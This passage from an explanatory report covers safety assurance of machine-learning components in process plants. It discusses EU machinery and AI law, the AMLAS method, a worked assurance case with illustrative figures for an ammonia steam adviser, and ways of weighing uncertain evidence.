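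The regulation's safety requirements also cover behaviour that changes after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the ways the system is intended to change. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that ensures a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must stay available for a year. These records would help engineers check stated confidence against results, but the regulation does not set a level of coverage or calibration.

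The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI safety component as high-risk if a product law listed in the Act requires an outside assessment. The Act's original list included machinery law. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. This accuracy describes performance over many cases, so a provider could declare it without stating the uncertainty of any single estimate.

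An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Because the Machinery Regulation covers the same components, manufacturers should check the current text of both laws to see which sets their duties, rather than rely on commentary about the 2024 version.

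| Instrument | What it asks about confidence | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUM | A budget of all significant uncertainties and a coverage interval | Voluntary, but other standards and contracts rely on it | In use |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Clauses on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence | Voluntary; a consortium's specification | Current since March 2024 |
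| Draft Annex 22 | Logged scores, a threshold and possibly an "undecided" outcome; no calibration | None as a draft; inspectors would apply the final version | Consultation draft on 4 November |
| FDA draft guidance | Evidence of credibility that suits the context and the risk | Non-binding | Draft of January 2025 |
| CISA guidance | Validation, drift monitoring and a failsafe | Non-binding | Published December 2025 |
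| Machinery Regulation | No level of confidence; outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Binding in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Declared accuracy for high-risk systems | Binding in the EU | In force; high-risk duties for products postponed to August 2028 |

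## What would a complete assurance case have to show?

Standards, guides and laws each cover part of what plant operators should know before they rely on a learned model. An assurance case combines these parts into one structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by a test, an analysis or a record. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require such cases.

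### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a University of York method for building the part of an assurance case that covers a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage because of what they find in a later one.

In the first stage, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide what the component must do to control them, without yet mentioning machine learning. In a self-driving car, for example, the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Other safeguards can reduce what the component has to achieve, but engineers who count on a human check must allow for automation bias.

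The second stage turns this into a requirement that testers can measure on the model. In the same example, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The requirements must cover performance on expected inputs and robustness to somewhat different ones, such as those from a failing sensor. This step is hard because no metric measures risk directly. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

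In the third stage, engineers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. In the fourth, they train the model and record the reasons for their choices. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen. In the last stage, engineers put the model into the real system, test it in realistic scenarios and set up monitoring of the assumptions behind the case.

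Paterson and colleagues name healthcare, vehicles and aerospace as areas where AMLAS has been used, so using it in a process plant would mean adapting it. AMLAS mainly addresses models trained offline on labelled examples, as most soft sensors are. The assurance case for a model that recommends actions also needs evidence about the effect of its recommendations, which old plant records cannot provide.

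### A case for the ammonia adviser

Suppose the plant wants software that proposes small cuts in steam flow, which operators accept or reject. All plant figures in this section are invented for illustration. As in the earlier shutdown example, the hazard is an overheated methanation reactor, which the plant tolerates once in 2,000 years, and other causes already produce one demand in ten years. The shutdown acts at 1.5% carbon monoxide and here fails on 0.4% of demands, so the adviser may add at most 0.025 a year:

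$$(0.1 + 0.025) \times 0.004 = 0.0005$$

A harmful proposal is one that would take the outlet above 0.40% if operators followed it. It rarely leads to a demand, because the software can cut steam by at most two steps. Suppose that one in 20 harmful proposals coincides with another upset that keeps pushing the carbon monoxide up, and that the fallback fails to stop one in ten of these rises. Five harmful proposals a year then cause $5 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ demands a year. The calculation assumes that operators veto none of them. Of the five, the engineers allow four for ordinary errors and one for drift not yet noticed.

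The adviser makes 500 proposals a year. The table lists the main claims, with the evidence for each and a finding that would defeat it:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors make at most 4 in 500 proposals harmful | 373 proposals carried out on separate days under supervision, none harmful | One harmful proposal in the trial |
| A one-step cut raises the outlet by at most 0.04 points | A trial that assigns small cuts at random | A larger rise with some feeds |
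| Advice appears only in the valid range: load of 90 to 100%, steady for four hours, catalyst at least a month old | Tests with readings from outside the range | Advice during start-up, or an unlisted condition that changes the errors |
| At least 90% of laboratory results stay below the model's stated 95% upper limit, in each approved regime | 200 effectively independent results, at most 12 above the limit | A thirteenth result above it, or misses that all follow one kind of event |
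| The plant detects a bias of one standard deviation within three days on average | Old records replayed with a bias added | A cut to two laboratory samples a day, which raises the average above five days |
| Restoring the standard steam flow stops a rise nine times in ten | 29 successful timed drills, some at night | A late response, or an alarm that shares a sensor with the model |

The 373 proposals come from the zero-failure formula used earlier for shutdowns, with a failure probability of 0.8%. The test is strict, since an adviser whose true failure rate is only 0.4% would pass it about one time in five. The plant can't replace the trial with a shadow deployment, in which the software runs unseen while operators work as before. That would test the estimates but not the effects of the proposed cuts, because nobody would make them.

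The evidence needed for the coverage claim limits how wide the valid range can be. If successive hits are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, getting the equivalent of 200 independent results takes about 1,800 actual results, or 300 days of sampling. The plant spends 80% of the year at 90 to 100% load, so collecting that evidence there would take about 375 days. It spends only 15% of the year at 80 to 90% load, where collecting the same evidence would take five and a half years. At 80 to 90% load, the screen should therefore show the estimate without any advice. At half load and during start-up, the adviser stays off.

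The allowance for drift determines how quickly drift must be detected. When the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03 points, the adviser may propose a cut only if the outlet estimate after the cut is at most 0.33%. If the estimates become 0.03 points too low, the chance that a proposal at this limit is harmful rises from 1% to 9%. The adviser makes about four proposals in three days, so an episode of that length adds at most about 0.4 harmful proposals. Two such episodes a year fit within the allowance of one harmful proposal. With six samples a day and eight hours for analysis, the cumulative-sum chart described earlier would detect the shift in about two days on average.

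The fallback has its own alarm, which relies on a methanation reactor thermocouple that neither the model nor the shutdown uses. If outlet carbon monoxide rises from 0.40% by at most 0.2 percentage points an hour and the extra steam takes effect within three hours, the level reaches at most 1.0%, which is still below the shutdown limit.

### How certain is the evidence?

The results behind a claim can be few, correlated or wrong, and an assurance case should show how much this weakens the claim. *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* (Lee, 2015) points out that evidence for a fixed safety target is often uncertain, so it is hard to show definitively that a system meets the target. For machine learning, *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) adds that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement and what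 value of the metric would be good enough.

They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) apply subjective logic to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand, because even a large test set may not represent the road well.

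A belief of 0.956 could mislead a plant manager because it is close to the share of cones found and is not the probability that the detector meets a particular requirement. That probability can be calculated from the same counts. For the ammonia model, suppose 10 of 200 laboratory results lie above the 95% upper limit, and all coverage values were equally plausible beforehand. If the results are independent, the probability that true coverage is at least 90% is about 99%. If correlation makes the results as informative as only 22 independent ones, that probability is about 66%, although the observed coverage is still 95%.

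Doubtful laboratory values reduce this probability further. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the reference gas was wrong, in which case the results provide little evidence about the true gas content, they support a probability of only about $0.9 \times 0.66 \approx 0.59$.

Herd and Burton, in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), also argue that the size of the data sets and the model's calibration should affect how much weight a metric gets. In an example from Fraunhofer, where they worked, a measured detection rate of 98% falls to a cautious estimate of 96%, and to about 95% after accounting for the model's calibration. Together, these corrections raise the estimated miss rate from 2% to about 5%.

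### Evidence for each situation

*CUBICS* keeps separate evidence for each situation in which a model works. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an image detector on 24,650 labelled people in driving photographs. The detector found 65% of them overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With a uniform prior, the estimated detection rate in that situation is 25%.

Herd and colleagues classify this situation as one where performance appears adequate but more testing is needed. Their counts suggest a firmer conclusion, because the 95% range for the detection rate, about 10 to 44%, is entirely below the overall figure. This range assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but people in the same photograph may not be.

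CUBICS can also combine the figures for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. For people, this gave the same 65% as pooling all the data, but with 21 times as much stated uncertainty. The combined figure still doesn't show the failures in fog, so an engineer has to look at the figure for each situation.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ask whether a target met in one condition holds in another. They rejected laser-scanner car detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested it unchanged in another, such as rain. The test can show that the target holds, show that it fails, or be inconclusive.

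Some thresholds failed in rain and at long distance when every frame was counted as independent. In rain, the uncertainty scores still separated right from wrong detections as well as before, so a good ranking did not guarantee that the limit held. But frames from one recording are not independent. When the data were counted by recording, neither of the two data sets was large enough to show that any target was met, and the failures were no longer proven. Some thresholds that passed when counted by frame rejected most of the correct detections, so the assurance case for an adviser should also report how often it gives advice.

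These studies come from vehicles, so their error rates do not apply to plants, but their rules for handling evidence do. Those rules are to keep a record for each regime, retest a limit before using it in a new regime, and count independent episodes. Identifying the regime is easier in a plant, where load and catalyst age are known, than in a car, whose estimate of the weather may be wrong. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each result between the possible situations. A plant would need to do this only for hidden conditions, such as an impurity in the feed.

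But a plant has far fewer results. Four load bands, three feeds, three catalyst ages and two seasons make 72 situations. At six results a day, each situation gets an average of about 30 a year, equivalent to perhaps three independent results. Engineers therefore have to choose a few regimes where they have reason to expect the errors to differ.

CUBICS also handles only success or failure, so a plant could use it to assess how often results fall inside their intervals, but not how large the errors are. It never discounts old evidence, which is a serious weakness when a catalyst ages. If 970 of 1,000 old results fell inside their intervals but only 80 of the latest 100 did, the combined rate is still above 95%. It also cannot cover a situation that nobody listed.

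### Changes after approval

Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the component. The plant therefore has to define what counts as a version. For the adviser, a version should include the network's weights, the processing of its inputs, the interval widths, the alarm thresholds and the valid range, because a change to any of them can change the advice. Changes in the plant can invalidate evidence too:

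| Change | Retest before advice resumes |
|---|---|
| Maintenance on an input sensor | Compare new estimates with laboratory results |
| New catalyst | Wait a month, then repeat the coverage test |
| New feed or operating recipe | Repeat the coverage test and the steam trial |
| New laboratory method | Analyse the same samples by both methods |
| Retrained model | Run it in shadow, then repeat every test that depended on the old one |
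| New interval widths | Check coverage on results not used to set them |

Frequent recalibration would be impractical if each new correction factor needed a full review. The plant could approve a rule in advance that lets software widen the intervals immediately but requires a review before narrowing them. Wider intervals make the adviser more cautious. At 1.5 times the original standard deviation, the highest permitted estimate falls to about 0.295%, so the adviser would stop proposing cuts at the normal level of 0.30%. The plant should log each widening, since a growing correction factor may be the first sign of a fault.

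The log should record, for every proposal, the sensor readings, the model version, the estimate and its interval, the operator's decision and the reason for it, and the later laboratory result. It must include rejected proposals because, as in the earlier example, operators' vetoes distort the adviser's success rate.

Herd and Heinemann connect such records to the case through safety performance indicators, which are measured values with thresholds. Each indicator is tied to a claim. Confidence in the claim grows slowly while the indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when the threshold is violated. They chose this rule because it responds quickly, and they accept that it departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. They demonstrated it only in a driving simulation.

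A single laboratory result above the 95% upper limit should not count as a violation, but more than 3 in a group of 20 could. If the model is calibrated and the results are independent, more than 3 would occur by chance in 1.6% of groups, or nearly twice a year at six samples a day.

Before approval, the plant should also set the criteria for withdrawing the adviser. One could be three harmful proposals in a month, which chance alone would produce about once in nine years at the tolerated rate of five a year. Others could be any proposal followed by a demand on the shutdown, or three days without laboratory results. Once withdrawn, the adviser should stay off until somebody outside the project has reviewed the cause.

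### Can a case justify a decision already made?

The main objection to assurance cases is that people often write them after management has decided to go ahead, and then look only for evidence that supports the decision. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official 2009 review found that the widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the safety case.

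The ammonia case could be abused in the same way. It assumes that one harmful proposal in 20 coincides with a worsening upset. If the true figure is one in five, the adviser causes 0.1 demands a year instead of 0.025, and the reactor overheats once in 1,250 years instead of 2,000. An engineer under pressure could choose whichever figure gives the desired answer. Khlaaf warns more generally that misused safety terms can give "a false sense of safety". Khlaaf also stresses that a system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm, so proof that the adviser saves steam is not evidence that it is safe.

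One response is independent review. Hawkins and colleagues say the degree of independence should match how critical the model is, and may require separate teams or organisations. But independent testers can confirm every coverage figure without questioning the one-in-20 assumption, so the reviewers also need authority over the hazard analysis.

A second reply is to list the defeaters, as in the last column of the claims table. This works best if the plant writes them down before the tests and makes someone other than the developers responsible for looking for each one. A project team could still leave out the most awkward defeaters, which is another reason to let outsiders add to the list.

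Field data are a check that the team can't dismiss, as long as the withdrawal criteria are binding. But the data accumulate slowly, and years without a demand would provide little evidence about the rare upsets that the one-in-20 figure concerns. To set that figure, the plant would do better to have outsiders examine its past upsets and to use the highest value they consider credible. If the case then fails, the plant has to allow fewer proposals or smaller cuts, or do without the adviser.
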